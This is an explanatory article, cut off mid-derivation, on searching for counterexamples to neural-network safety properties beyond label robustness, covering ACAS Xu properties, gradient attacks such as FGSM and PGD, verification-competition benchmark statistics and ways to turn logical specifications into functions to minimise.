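# Counterexample search for neural network safety properties beyond classification robustness

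## What a safety property and a counterexample are

A safety property is a written rule that limits a neural network's output for every input in some range. Counterexample search looks for a counterexample, an input in that range for which the output breaks the rule. Engineers apply the method to networks that steer drones, keep aircraft apart or sort images, which can be accurate on average and still produce a dangerous output for a rare input. Most published searches look for a slight change to an input that flips a classifier's label, but many of the rules that matter in a vehicle or an aircraft don't involve labels.

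Ordinary testing cannot cover every input here, because inputs such as distances and angles are continuous. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance. Earlier certification work in that field included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network may still misbehave between the tested points.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function N that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. For example, the input may be a 200 by 200 pixel grey image, represented as 40,000 numbers. The output may be a score for each possible label, or a physical quantity such as a steering angle. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0,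 z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A toy network, small enough to work out by hand, has two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden values and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y1 = 2·h1 + h2 + 0.1, y2 = h2

Here, y1 could be how hard a drone steers and y2 its estimated risk of collision. A sensible rule is that the drone should not swerve when the risk is low, which can be written as "if y2 ≤ 0.1, then y1 ≤ 1.5".

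A *property* pairs an input region X with an output set Y, and a network satisfies the property when every input in X produces an output in Y. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

x ∈ X ⇒ N(x) ∈ Y.

For the toy network, X is the whole unit square. The rule is an if-then statement, which fails only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the output set Y contains every pair of outputs with y2 > 0.1 or y1 ≤ 1.5.

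A *specification* is a set of properties, and a network satisfies it only if it satisfies all of them. Researchers usually restrict the shapes of X and Y so that software can handle them. In *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021), X is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, and Y is any combination, by "and" and "or", of inequalities on the outputs. This restriction is fairly mild, since a finite collection of flat-sided shapes can approximate any closed and bounded region as closely as desired. It is more limiting that Y must be the same for every input in X, so a rule whose output limit depends on the input has to be split into several properties. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) does this for a network that predicts which block of a sorted database holds a given key.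 The prediction may be off by at most one block, so the permitted answers depend on the key, and the specification needs one property per block, 304 in the larger version.

A *counterexample* is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. The toy network has one at the corner (1, 0), where h1 = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The steering y1 is therefore 2.1, well over 1.5, while the estimated risk y2 is 0. At (1, 0.3), y1 is 1.8 but y2 is 0.3, so the limit on steering does not apply and the input is not a counterexample. The unsafe inputs form a patch around the corner that covers about 3.6 per cent of the square.

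Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once. The one complication is that computers round numbers, so two programs can get slightly different outputs from the same network and input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers of the field's annual contest changed their rules for this reason. Earlier rounds allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another produced an input that broke it only within the tolerance, and both could count as right. Now the submitted input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If that output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the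 finding does not count against a rival's proof. An input for which the toy network outputs y1 = 1.49995 and y2 = 0 would fall within this margin, while the corner (1, 0) is far outside it.

The competition's files, written in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, list the conditions for a counterexample rather than the property itself. For the toy network, these are 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, y2 ≤ 0.1 and y1 > 1.5. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that some input meets all the conditions, so the network violates the property. "Unsat" means that no input does, so the property holds.

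### Falsifiers and verifiers

A *falsifier* only searches for counterexamples. The counterexamples it reports are real, but it can miss others. A *verifier* tries to prove the property for every input in the region. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is complete for networks built from ReLUs. Exact verification is computationally hard, so many verifiers use approximations and sometimes return "unknown".

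In the toy network, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, so y1 cannot exceed 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1. This bound proves a rule such as y1 ≤ 3.5, but it is too loose to prove y1 ≤ 2.5. That rule also holds, because h1 and h2 cannot both reach 1 at the same input and the true maximum of y1 is 2.1. A verifier that used only the 3.1 bound would have to return "unknown" for y1 ≤ 2.5 or raise a false alarm.

People who write about proof define *sound* and *complete* differently from those who write about search. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "holds", and complete if it never answers "unknown" and its "violated" answers are always correct. Boetius and colleagues start from search, and call a tool sound if the violations it reports are guaranteed to be real, and complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. A falsifier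 is sound and incomplete under both definitions, but under the first it is sound only because it never claims that a property holds. Boetius and colleagues also reserve the name "verifier" for complete tools, although people in the field commonly use it for tools that sometimes give up as well.

Many tools both search for counterexamples and try to prove the property. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property by calculating bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither works. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the input region, refines the promising points, and returns "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The tool's own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because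 a range built from sampled outputs can be too narrow, though never too wide.

### Robustness as a special case

The rule behind most of the literature fits the same mould. Take an input x0 that a classifier labels c, and a small radius ε. The robustness property has

X = {x : |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every input i}

Y = {y : y_c > y_j for every other label j}.

The input region is a small box around x0, and the output set contains every list of scores in which label c comes first. Other distance measures give regions of other shapes. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker's task with three conditions: the altered input must be admissible, it must lie within a set distance of the original, and it must change the model's behaviour in a specified way. An analyst can use the first condition to keep altered inputs realistic,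 by admitting only changes such as a shift in brightness and excluding arbitrary noise.

A robustness property concerns a single input x0. Katz and colleagues tested one aircraft network at five arbitrary inputs and several radii. At one input, Reluplex found a change of label within a radius of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. At others, the label stayed the same out to a radius of 0.1. These results don't show whether the network is robust at any other input. Covering more inputs requires more properties. Boetius and colleagues combined 25 properties, one per image, in a specification for a network that reads handwritten digits, but they concede that specifications of that size have no practical relevance.

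### Properties that need no label

In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer describe two classes of property besides robustness. One class, reachability properties, restricts a network's output values. The simplest of these properties limit a single number. For example, a network that sets the speed of an autonomous vehicle should never request a higher speed than the vehicle can physically reach. Because this network doesn't output labels, it can't be tested for label changes.

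Other rules link several outputs. DroNet, a network that flies a small drone from camera images, predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision. Shriver and colleagues test it against the rule that if the probability is at most 0.1, the angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The toy drone's rule is a simplified version of this one. A sharp turn is acceptable when a collision is likely, and a low collision probability is not a fault by itself, so a search must check both outputs together to find a violation.

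The remaining class of properties compares two networks, or one network's outputs on two inputs. Engineers often shrink a network before they install it, by pruning connections or storing the weights with fewer digits, and they may want the smaller version to give the same output as the original on every input. Shriver and colleagues call such requirements differential properties. Joining the two networks into one larger function lets us state a differential property as an input region and an output set. Katz and colleagues use the same method to compare two inputs. They place two copies of a network side by side, require the inputs to differ by at most δ, and check whether each pair of corresponding outputs differs by at most ε. The combined network has twice as many ReLUs and a far larger input region, and they could prove the property only for small networks.

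Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard query language, had no direct way to state such comparisons. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so users merged networks into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is no longer what runs in deployment. Their new version lets a query refer to several networks, or to several applications of the same network.

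Properties also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A *global* property applies to every input the network accepts. The toy drone's rule is global, and so is DroNet's, which covers every possible image. A *local* property applies only within a designated region, such as the small box around x0. A search has a natural starting point for a local robustness property but not for a global property. A useful classifier must assign more than one label, and wherever two labels meet, there are arbitrarily close pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. The two-copy rule of Katz and colleagues, which they call global robustness, therefore requires similar scores rather than matching labels.

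### ACAS Xu

The standard test case for properties beyond robustness is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design stores advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worry for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, its developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five inputs:

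- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second.

Two more quantities determine which of the 45 networks the system uses: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps. The outputs y1 to y5 are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system advises the action with the *lowest* score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

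Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first two share an input region, in which the intruder is far away and much slower:

ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60, with θ and ψ free.

In metric terms, the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flies at no more than 18 metres per second, while the aircraft flies at 349 metres per second or more. The inequalities leave some sides of the region unbounded, but each network accepts only a bounded range of inputs, so in practice X is a closed box.

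Property 1 states that the score for clear of conflict never exceeds a fixed threshold:

Y = {y : y1 ≤ 1500}.

Property 2 states that clear of conflict never has the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options:

Y = {y : y1 ≤ max(y2, y3, y4, y5)}.

Property 1 limits one output, and property 2 relates all five. The other eight concern which advisory the network selects. For example, property 5 requires "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Like robustness, this requires one label throughout a region, but an engineer chose the region to represent a flight situation rather than drawing it around a sample input.

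Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of them and a proof for one. Katz and colleagues report that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The inputs did violate property 2, but the property was stricter than necessary. By contrast, the counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A counterexample proves that a network violates a rule, but someone who knows the application still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

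The networks are still regularly used as a benchmark. The 2026 competition ran 186 queries on them, and its extended track added two new sets, isomorphic and monotonic ACAS Xu, with 50 queries each. Ladner and colleagues list both sets as available only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB.

Property 2 also shows that a network can violate a property without a change in its label. Suppose that "strong left" has the lowest score at two neighbouring inputs, and that "clear of conflict" has the second-highest score at the first and the highest at the second. The network gives the same advice at both inputs, but only the second violates the property.

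In the toy network, the label cannot change. The difference between the outputs is y1 − y2 = 2·h1 + 0.1, and h1 is never negative, so y1 exceeds y2 by at least 0.1 on every input. If the larger output counts as the label, the label is "steering" across the entire square. A robustness attack would therefore find no counterexample there, even though the drone swerves at (1, 0) when there is no risk.

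## Attacks that look for a changed label, and why most stop there

A robustness attack starts from an input x0 that a classifier labels correctly, and changes it slightly to make the network give a different label. The attacker needs a number that shows how close the network is to a mistake, and training already supplies one. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower a *loss*, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy,

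J(x, c) = −log p(c | x),

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label c. Training changes the weights to lower this number. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise it.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) looks for a changed label in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a linear approximation of the loss.

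The attacker supplies the network, the input x0, its correct label c and a radius ε, and may change each input by at most ε. This region is a box around x0, also known as an L-infinity ball, because it limits only the largest change to any single input. Finding the highest loss in the box is hard, since the loss is a complicated function of what may be thousands of inputs. Very close to x0, though, it is almost linear. Let g_i be the slope of the loss as input i increases, so that the list g = (g_1, ..., g_n) is the gradient. Then for a small change η,

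J(x0 + η, c) ≈ J(x0, c) + g_1·η_1 + ... + g_n·η_n.

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The box lets each η_i take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can choose each one separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is η_i = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε·|g_i| to the loss. The whole attack is therefore

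x' = x0 + ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε·(|g_1| + ... + |g_n|).

Suppose a network has three inputs with slopes 0.5, −2 and 0.01, and ε is 0.1. The attack changes the inputs by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, for a predicted rise of 0.251. Moving the third input adds only 0.001, but the box limits each input separately, so moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the attacker had to limit the straight-line distance instead, the best step would follow the gradient, and most of the change would go to the second input.

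A single pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all n slopes at once, so the attack takes little more computation than running the network. Its output x' is only a candidate until the attacker runs the network on it and checks whether the label has changed.

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with two labels, the signed step is exactly the worst change in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 99 per cent. FGSM also worked on the neural networks of the time. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

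Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that many tiny changes add up. If a linear function has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the signed step changes its output by ε·m·n. For an image of 40,000 pixels, with weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per pixel, the output changes by 2.8, although no single pixel changes visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They argue that ReLU networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them.

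### Many smaller steps

The slopes at x0 become less accurate as the input moves away from it. The obvious remedy is to take a smaller step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Each round computes

x_(t+1) = Clip(x_t + α · sign(g_t)),

where g_t is the gradient at the current input x_t and α is the step size. The clipping operation moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step, and chose the number of steps so that the search could reach the edge of the box with a little to spare. A radius of 8 took 10 steps, and a radius of 16 took 20.

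On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3, an image classifier, even at the smallest radius tested. Larger radii barely reduced accuracy further until the radius ε passed 32. BIM caused more errors than FGSM at radii below 48, and its finer changes left the picture recognisable.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version today. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

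x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(g_t)),

where Π, the projection, moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For a box, projecting is the same as clipping, so the formula matches BIM's. The difference is where the search begins. BIM always starts at x0 and gives the same answer every time. PGD starts at a random point in the region, so the attacker can run it again and again and keep the best result.

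Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They took several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs ended at inputs that were far apart, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but acknowledge that their runs could have missed isolated points with a much higher loss. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark whose proposers deliberately planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so such points can be built. The experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also covers only one kind of objective, the training loss, in one kind of region, a small box around an image. It gives little reason to expect equally consistent results for a rule about an aircraft's whole range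 of speeds and headings.

Other attacks also look for a changed label but search for it differently. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, whereas FGSM looks for the most damaging change within a fixed radius. As Dreossi and colleagues summarise it, DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and makes the smallest change that should flip the label. Black-box attacks don't use the target network's gradient. In one common form, the attacker submits inputs, records the labels, trains a substitute network on them and attacks the substitute, since an input that fools one network often fools another.

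### The same step with a different objective

The toy drone network is an example where the safety rule is not about labels. It outputs steering y1 = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1 and collision risk y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). An input is unsafe if y1 > 1.5 although y2 ≤ 0.1, and such inputs lie near the corner (1, 0).

Suppose a label attack starts at (0.6, 0.3), where y1 = 0.7 and y2 = 0, and uses a step of 0.4. If the larger output counts as the label, the label is "steering", and the attack tries to change it by lowering y1 − y2. With two labels, raising the cross-entropy is equivalent. The difference equals 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.1, so its slope is 2 for x1 and −2 for x2. The attack therefore lowers x1 by 0.4 and raises x2 by 0.4, reaching (0.2, 0.7).

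According to the linear approximation, the difference should fall from 0.7 to −0.9 and the label should change. But the first ReLU reaches zero as soon as x1 and x2 are equal, so the difference stops falling at 0.1 and the label stays the same. Smaller steps don't help, because the difference can't go below 0.1 anywhere in the square. The search has also moved away from the unsafe corner, to (0.2, 0.7), where the steering output is 0.1, the lowest value the network can produce.

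Now keep everything the same except the objective, and lower this instead:

f = max(y2 − 0.1, 1.5 − y1).

This number is negative when the network breaks the rule, with risk below 0.1 and steering above 1.5. At (0.6, 0.3) the two terms are −0.1 and 0.8, so f = 0.8 and the second term determines the slopes. They are −2 for x1 and 2 for x2, the opposite of the slopes in the label attack. To lower f, the search raises x1 by 0.4 and lowers x2 by 0.4, which gives (1, −0.1). Clipping to the square gives (1, 0), where y1 = 2.1, y2 = 0 and f = −0.1, so the search has found a counterexample in one step.

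The success test also has to change. Even if a label attack started at (1, 0), it would report nothing and step away to (0.6, 0.4).

The search can still fail with a better objective. In the quarter of the square where x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 < 1, both ReLUs are off and every slope is zero, so a search that starts there cannot move. The point (0.2, 0.7), where the label attack ended, is in this region. The simplest remedy is to restart from random points, which works the same way for either objective.

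The gradient method behind adversarial attacks can search for violations of properties other than robustness, but the tools published by 2021 had the label objective and the label test built in. Shriver and colleagues described those tools fairly when they wrote that year that, to their knowledge, adversarial attacks could falsify only robustness properties. People who build verification benchmarks already use the method for other properties too. One benchmark set in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report concerns networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid rather than labels, and its rules limit how far a prediction may violate physical and operating constraints. The proposers used PGD to see whether violations were easy to find, and adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation accordingly.

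### Why labels became the default

An attack on a classifier can use the training loss as its objective. The software that trained the network can also compute the loss's gradient, and a higher loss generally means that the network is closer to a mistake. To test the drone's rule, someone has to write a function such as f and check that it turns negative when the rule fails. Fuzzers, which generate inputs at random and check the outputs, require similar work. Shriver and colleagues point out that fuzzers can test more than robustness, but that each new type of property needs its own objective function and its own rules for altering inputs.

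A labelled example x0 also supplies the correct answer for nearby inputs, because the attacker assumes that they share its label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. This assumption turns any labelled test set into a large specification. Kurakin and colleagues had 50,000 images with known labels, and so 50,000 properties for each radius, without writing any of them by hand. The specification for ACAS Xu, by contrast, has ten properties, and people who understood the aircraft had to write each one.

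The input region is just as easy to obtain, since a single number ε defines it. For images, there is also an argument for a particular size. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier's output should not depend on differences smaller than that. Mądry and colleagues use the box as a stand-in for images that look alike, and say that finding better measures of similarity is important future research. There is no standard radius for an aircraft's speed or the distance to an intruder.

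Choosing ε is still a way of writing a specification, and the choice can be wrong. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM with a radius of 128, on a scale of 0 to 255, made their images unrecognisable even to people. A changed label is hardly a fault for such an image, because the original label may no longer be right. They limited their later experiments to radii of 16 or less, where a person sees slight noise at most.

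### What the benchmarks contain

Benchmarks could reinforce these habits, because a method that handles only labels looks complete if the benchmarks contain little else. Shriver and colleagues surveyed the properties used to evaluate verification tools up to about 2020. Their table lists 6,631 properties in 17 sets, excluding the two benchmarks they created themselves. Of these, 6,099 (92 per cent) are robustness properties. The rest are 216 properties that restrict output values, 314 that compare two networks, and two about the behaviour of a cruise-control system over time. The ten ACAS Xu properties appear twice, but removing the duplicates doesn't change the percentage.

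The count of properties exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. The evaluation of one verifier, ERAN, contributed 3,300 robustness properties on digits and small photographs, half of the survey's total. Large numbers are easy to produce when each labelled image yields a property. Of the 17 sets, nine contain only robustness properties, three are mixed and five contain none.

The annual verification competition provides more recent figures. Its 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 sets, with each instance combining a property, a network and a time limit. Judging by the descriptions and applications that Ladner and colleagues list, 11 of the sets test whether a classifier keeps the right label, and they contain 2,305 instances, or 68 per cent. Another three sets, with 252 instances, are mixed or hard to classify. Counting all of those as robustness would raise the share to 76 per cent.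 The competition also lists the number of separate specifications in each set, which is closer to what Shriver and colleagues counted. The label sets account for 75 per cent of those specifications.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 benchmark sets in the regular track. Seven of them concern labels, nearly the same proportion as a year later.

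| Collection | What is counted | Label properties | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Shriver and colleagues | properties | 6,099 | 6,631 | 92% |
| Survey by Shriver and colleagues | sets with only label properties | 9 | 17 | 53% |
| 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues | sets | 7 | 16 | 44% |
| 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues | sets | 11 | 24 | 46% |
| 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues | specifications | 2,059 | 2,763 | 75% |
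| 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues | instances | 2,305 | 3,373 | 68% |

Most instances still concern labels, though the share is smaller than in the survey. The comparison is rough, since Shriver and colleagues gathered properties from research papers, while the competition's participants vote on which sets to include. The 2026 figure is also strongly affected by one set of 1,080 instances about small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Without that set, the share of label instances would fall to 53 per cent.

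A label attack has to leave out the other ten sets, which contain 816 instances. Besides ACAS Xu and the electricity grid, these sets include networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, find records in a database or keep a small flying vehicle stable. One group of properties requires the estimated life to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given limits. The extended track, for sets that fewer than half of the participants voted for, has new ACAS Xu sets and 50 instances on adaptive cruise control.

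The competition's scoring also gives tool builders a reason to go beyond labels. Each set counts equally, regardless of size, and the best tool on a set receives 100 points. A tool that matched the best result on all 11 label sets and solved nothing else would score 1,100. In 2026, that would have been less than half the winner's 2,344 and slightly below the fifth-placed tool's 1,149.5.

### The case for label attacks

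A label attack is the right test when the changed label is itself the harm, as when a malware filter accepts a malicious program after a small change to the file. These attacks can also work when the attacker can't edit the model's input directly. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that Inception still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

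Label attacks also make results easy to compare, because two laboratories that use the same test set, radius and attack can each report one accuracy figure. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks the team tried. The team released its code and invited others to break the networks, and nobody would have needed to discuss what counted as a failure. It is harder to agree on a written rule. The second ACAS Xu property, for example, was too strict.

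A changed label can be trivial. ImageNet has many closely related classes, so an attack may succeed by making the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues found such errors uninteresting and devised a variant of BIM that pushes the network towards the label to which it assigns the lowest probability, so that it might classify a dog as an aeroplane. These mistakes are more striking, but the attack still targets only a label and ignores whether the network's other conclusions about the image are consistent with that label.

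### Attacking a rule about concepts

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to attack that consistency directly. Their example is a network that recognises traffic signs, with the rule

red and octagonal → stop sign.

An ordinary classifier has no output for "red" or "octagonal", but it may well have learned to detect both in order to recognise stop signs. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose keeping the network's weights fixed and training a small linear classifier for each concept on the values in a hidden layer, using a modest number of labelled images. This gives the network an extra output for each concept, between 0 and 1, for its confidence that the concept is present.

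To obtain an objective, they use fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" from true and false to all values between 0 and 1. In one version, "and" is multiplication and "not a" is 1 − a. The truth value of the stop-sign rule is then

1 − red · octagonal · (1 − stop sign).

Suppose the network starts with confidences of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. The truth value is 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.964. If an attack lowers only the stop-sign confidence, to 0.1, the truth value drops to 0.352, because the network still detects a red octagon but no longer a stop sign. If the attack lowers red to 0.1 as well, the truth value is 0.928. Both results would count as successes for a label attack because the label has changed, but the second is consistent with the rule because the network no longer detects red. Since the formula has usable gradients, unmodified PGD or a similar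 method can minimise its truth value.

Under a related rule, a sign that is not octagonal is not a stop sign. An attack can break this rule by making the network stop detecting the octagon while still classifying the sign as a stop sign. An attack that looks only for a changed label would miss this fault because the label doesn't change.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove two results about such rules, the first being that ordinary label attacks are a special case of searching for violations of them. A rule of the form "if A, then label c" becomes the requirement "label c" when A is always true, and a label attack tries to break that requirement. A similar argument covers attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

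The second result is that adding a condition to a rule never enlarges the set of outputs that violate it. An input breaks "if A, then label c" only when A is true and c is false, but it breaks "label c" whenever c is false. Every output that breaks the conditional rule therefore breaks the unconditional one too. In the toy network, for instance, the input (1, 0.3) breaks the plain limit y1 ≤ 1.5 but not the drone's conditional rule.

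Dankworth and Schwalbe describe this as a smaller search space and hope it will make the search more efficient. The proof doesn't establish that it will, because it shows only that there are fewer outputs to aim for. The attacker still has to search the same inputs, and a smaller set of outputs may well be harder to reach. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect that fooling the concept detectors will generally be easier than breaking the logic. The result also doesn't mean that general properties have fewer counterexamples than label properties, because it only compares a rule with the same rule without its condition. The toy network, for example, violates the drone's rule but not the label property.

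Dankworth and Schwalbe call their work a position paper and report no experiments, but they describe tests they plan to run on MNIST, German traffic signs and ImageNet. The added concept detectors also make mistakes, which complicates those tests. If an altered image appears to break the stop-sign rule, the error may be in the network's reasoning about a red octagon or in the small classifier that detects "octagonal" from the hidden layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe also warn that retraining the network on the inputs they find could make the detectors unreliable, because it would change the hidden layers the detectors depend on.

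## Turning a specification into a function to minimise

A gradient search needs a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to breaking the rule. For the toy drone, f = max(y2 − 0.1, 1.5 − y1) is such a number, and it is easy to write by hand because the rule is short. For longer rules, software can build the function from the rule's text by turning each comparison into a number and each "and" or "or" into an operation on those numbers. There are several correct ways to do this, and they all give the same counterexamples, but the resulting functions have different slopes for the search to follow.

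### "And" as a minimum, "or" as a maximum

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues call their function the *satisfaction function*. It takes three steps to build:

1. Write every comparison in the form g(y) ≥ 0, so that "y1 ≤ 1500" becomes 1500 − y1 ≥ 0. The number g(y) is the margin by which the output meets the comparison, and it is negative when the comparison fails.
2. Arrange the rule as a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of comparisons joined by "or". Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, and every combination of "and" and "or" has one.
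3. Take the largest margin in each clause, and then the smallest of those results.

In symbols,

f(x) = min over clauses i of (max over comparisons j in clause i of g_ij(N(x))).

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues prove that a network violates a property exactly when some input in X makes f negative. When a clause fails, all its comparisons fail, so even its largest margin is negative. If any clause fails, the rule fails and the smallest clause value is negative. The same reasoning works in reverse, from a negative f to a failed rule.

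ACAS Xu property 1, which says that the score for clear of conflict never exceeds 1500, has a single comparison:

f = 1500 − y1.

Property 2 says that clear of conflict never has the highest score, so at least one other score must be as high. That is one clause with four comparisons, y1 ≤ y2 or y1 ≤ y3 and so on, which gives

f = max(y2, y3, y4, y5) − y1.

Property 8 needs both operations. In its region, the advisory must be clear of conflict or weak left, so y1 or y2 must be lower than each of the other three scores. That makes three clauses, such as "y1 < y3 or y2 < y3", and the function simplifies to

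f = min(y3, y4, y5) − min(y1, y2).

An indexing error in the function can prevent the search from finding counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues print the function for property 2 with y1 among the scores in the maximum. Taken literally, that function is never negative, because the maximum is always at least y1, so a search that used it would find nothing in any network. This must be a misprint, since they go on to repair networks that violate the property. Evaluating the function on an output that clearly violates the property can reveal this kind of error.

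Boetius and colleagues also give a looser definition, in which a satisfaction function is any function of the output that is zero or more on the permitted set Y and negative everywhere else. A property then holds exactly when the function's minimum over the input region is not negative, so verification becomes a minimisation problem. A function that equals 1 for every permitted output and −1 for every forbidden one meets this definition, but a gradient search cannot use it because it is flat on both sets.

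### "And" as a sum, "or" as a product

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, describe a system that trains and queries networks with logical rules. DL2 translates a formula φ into a loss L(φ) that is never negative:

L(a ≤ b) = max(a − b, 0)

L(a ≠ b) = ξ if a equals b, and 0 otherwise

L(φ and ψ) = L(φ) + L(ψ)

L(φ or ψ) = L(φ) · L(ψ)

Here, ξ is a positive constant, which Fischer and colleagues set to 1. DL2 translates a < b into "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". It translates a = b into "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", which gives the loss |a − b|. DL2 has no numerical operation for "not", so it rewrites the formula to remove it. For example, "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ or not ψ", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a.

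By the correctness theorem, L(φ) is zero exactly when φ holds. This holds for each comparison by construction. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, which matches "and", and a product is zero if at least one factor is zero, which matches "or". The theorem therefore extends to any formula built from comparisons.

To find a counterexample to φ, the search minimises L(not φ), and a loss of zero means it has found one. Maximising L(φ) works much worse, because L(φ) is zero wherever φ holds, and a search that starts from an input satisfying φ has no gradient to follow. For the toy drone, φ holds on about 96.4 per cent of the square.

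For property 1, the loss to minimise is max(1500 − y1, 0), plus ξ if y1 is exactly 1500. While the property holds, this loss has the same slope as the satisfaction function. Once y1 passes 1500, the loss stays at zero, but the satisfaction function keeps falling, so minimising it can find a worse violation.

For property 2, ignoring ties, the loss is

max(y2 − y1, 0) + max(y3 − y1, 0) + max(y4 − y1, 0) + max(y5 − y1, 0).

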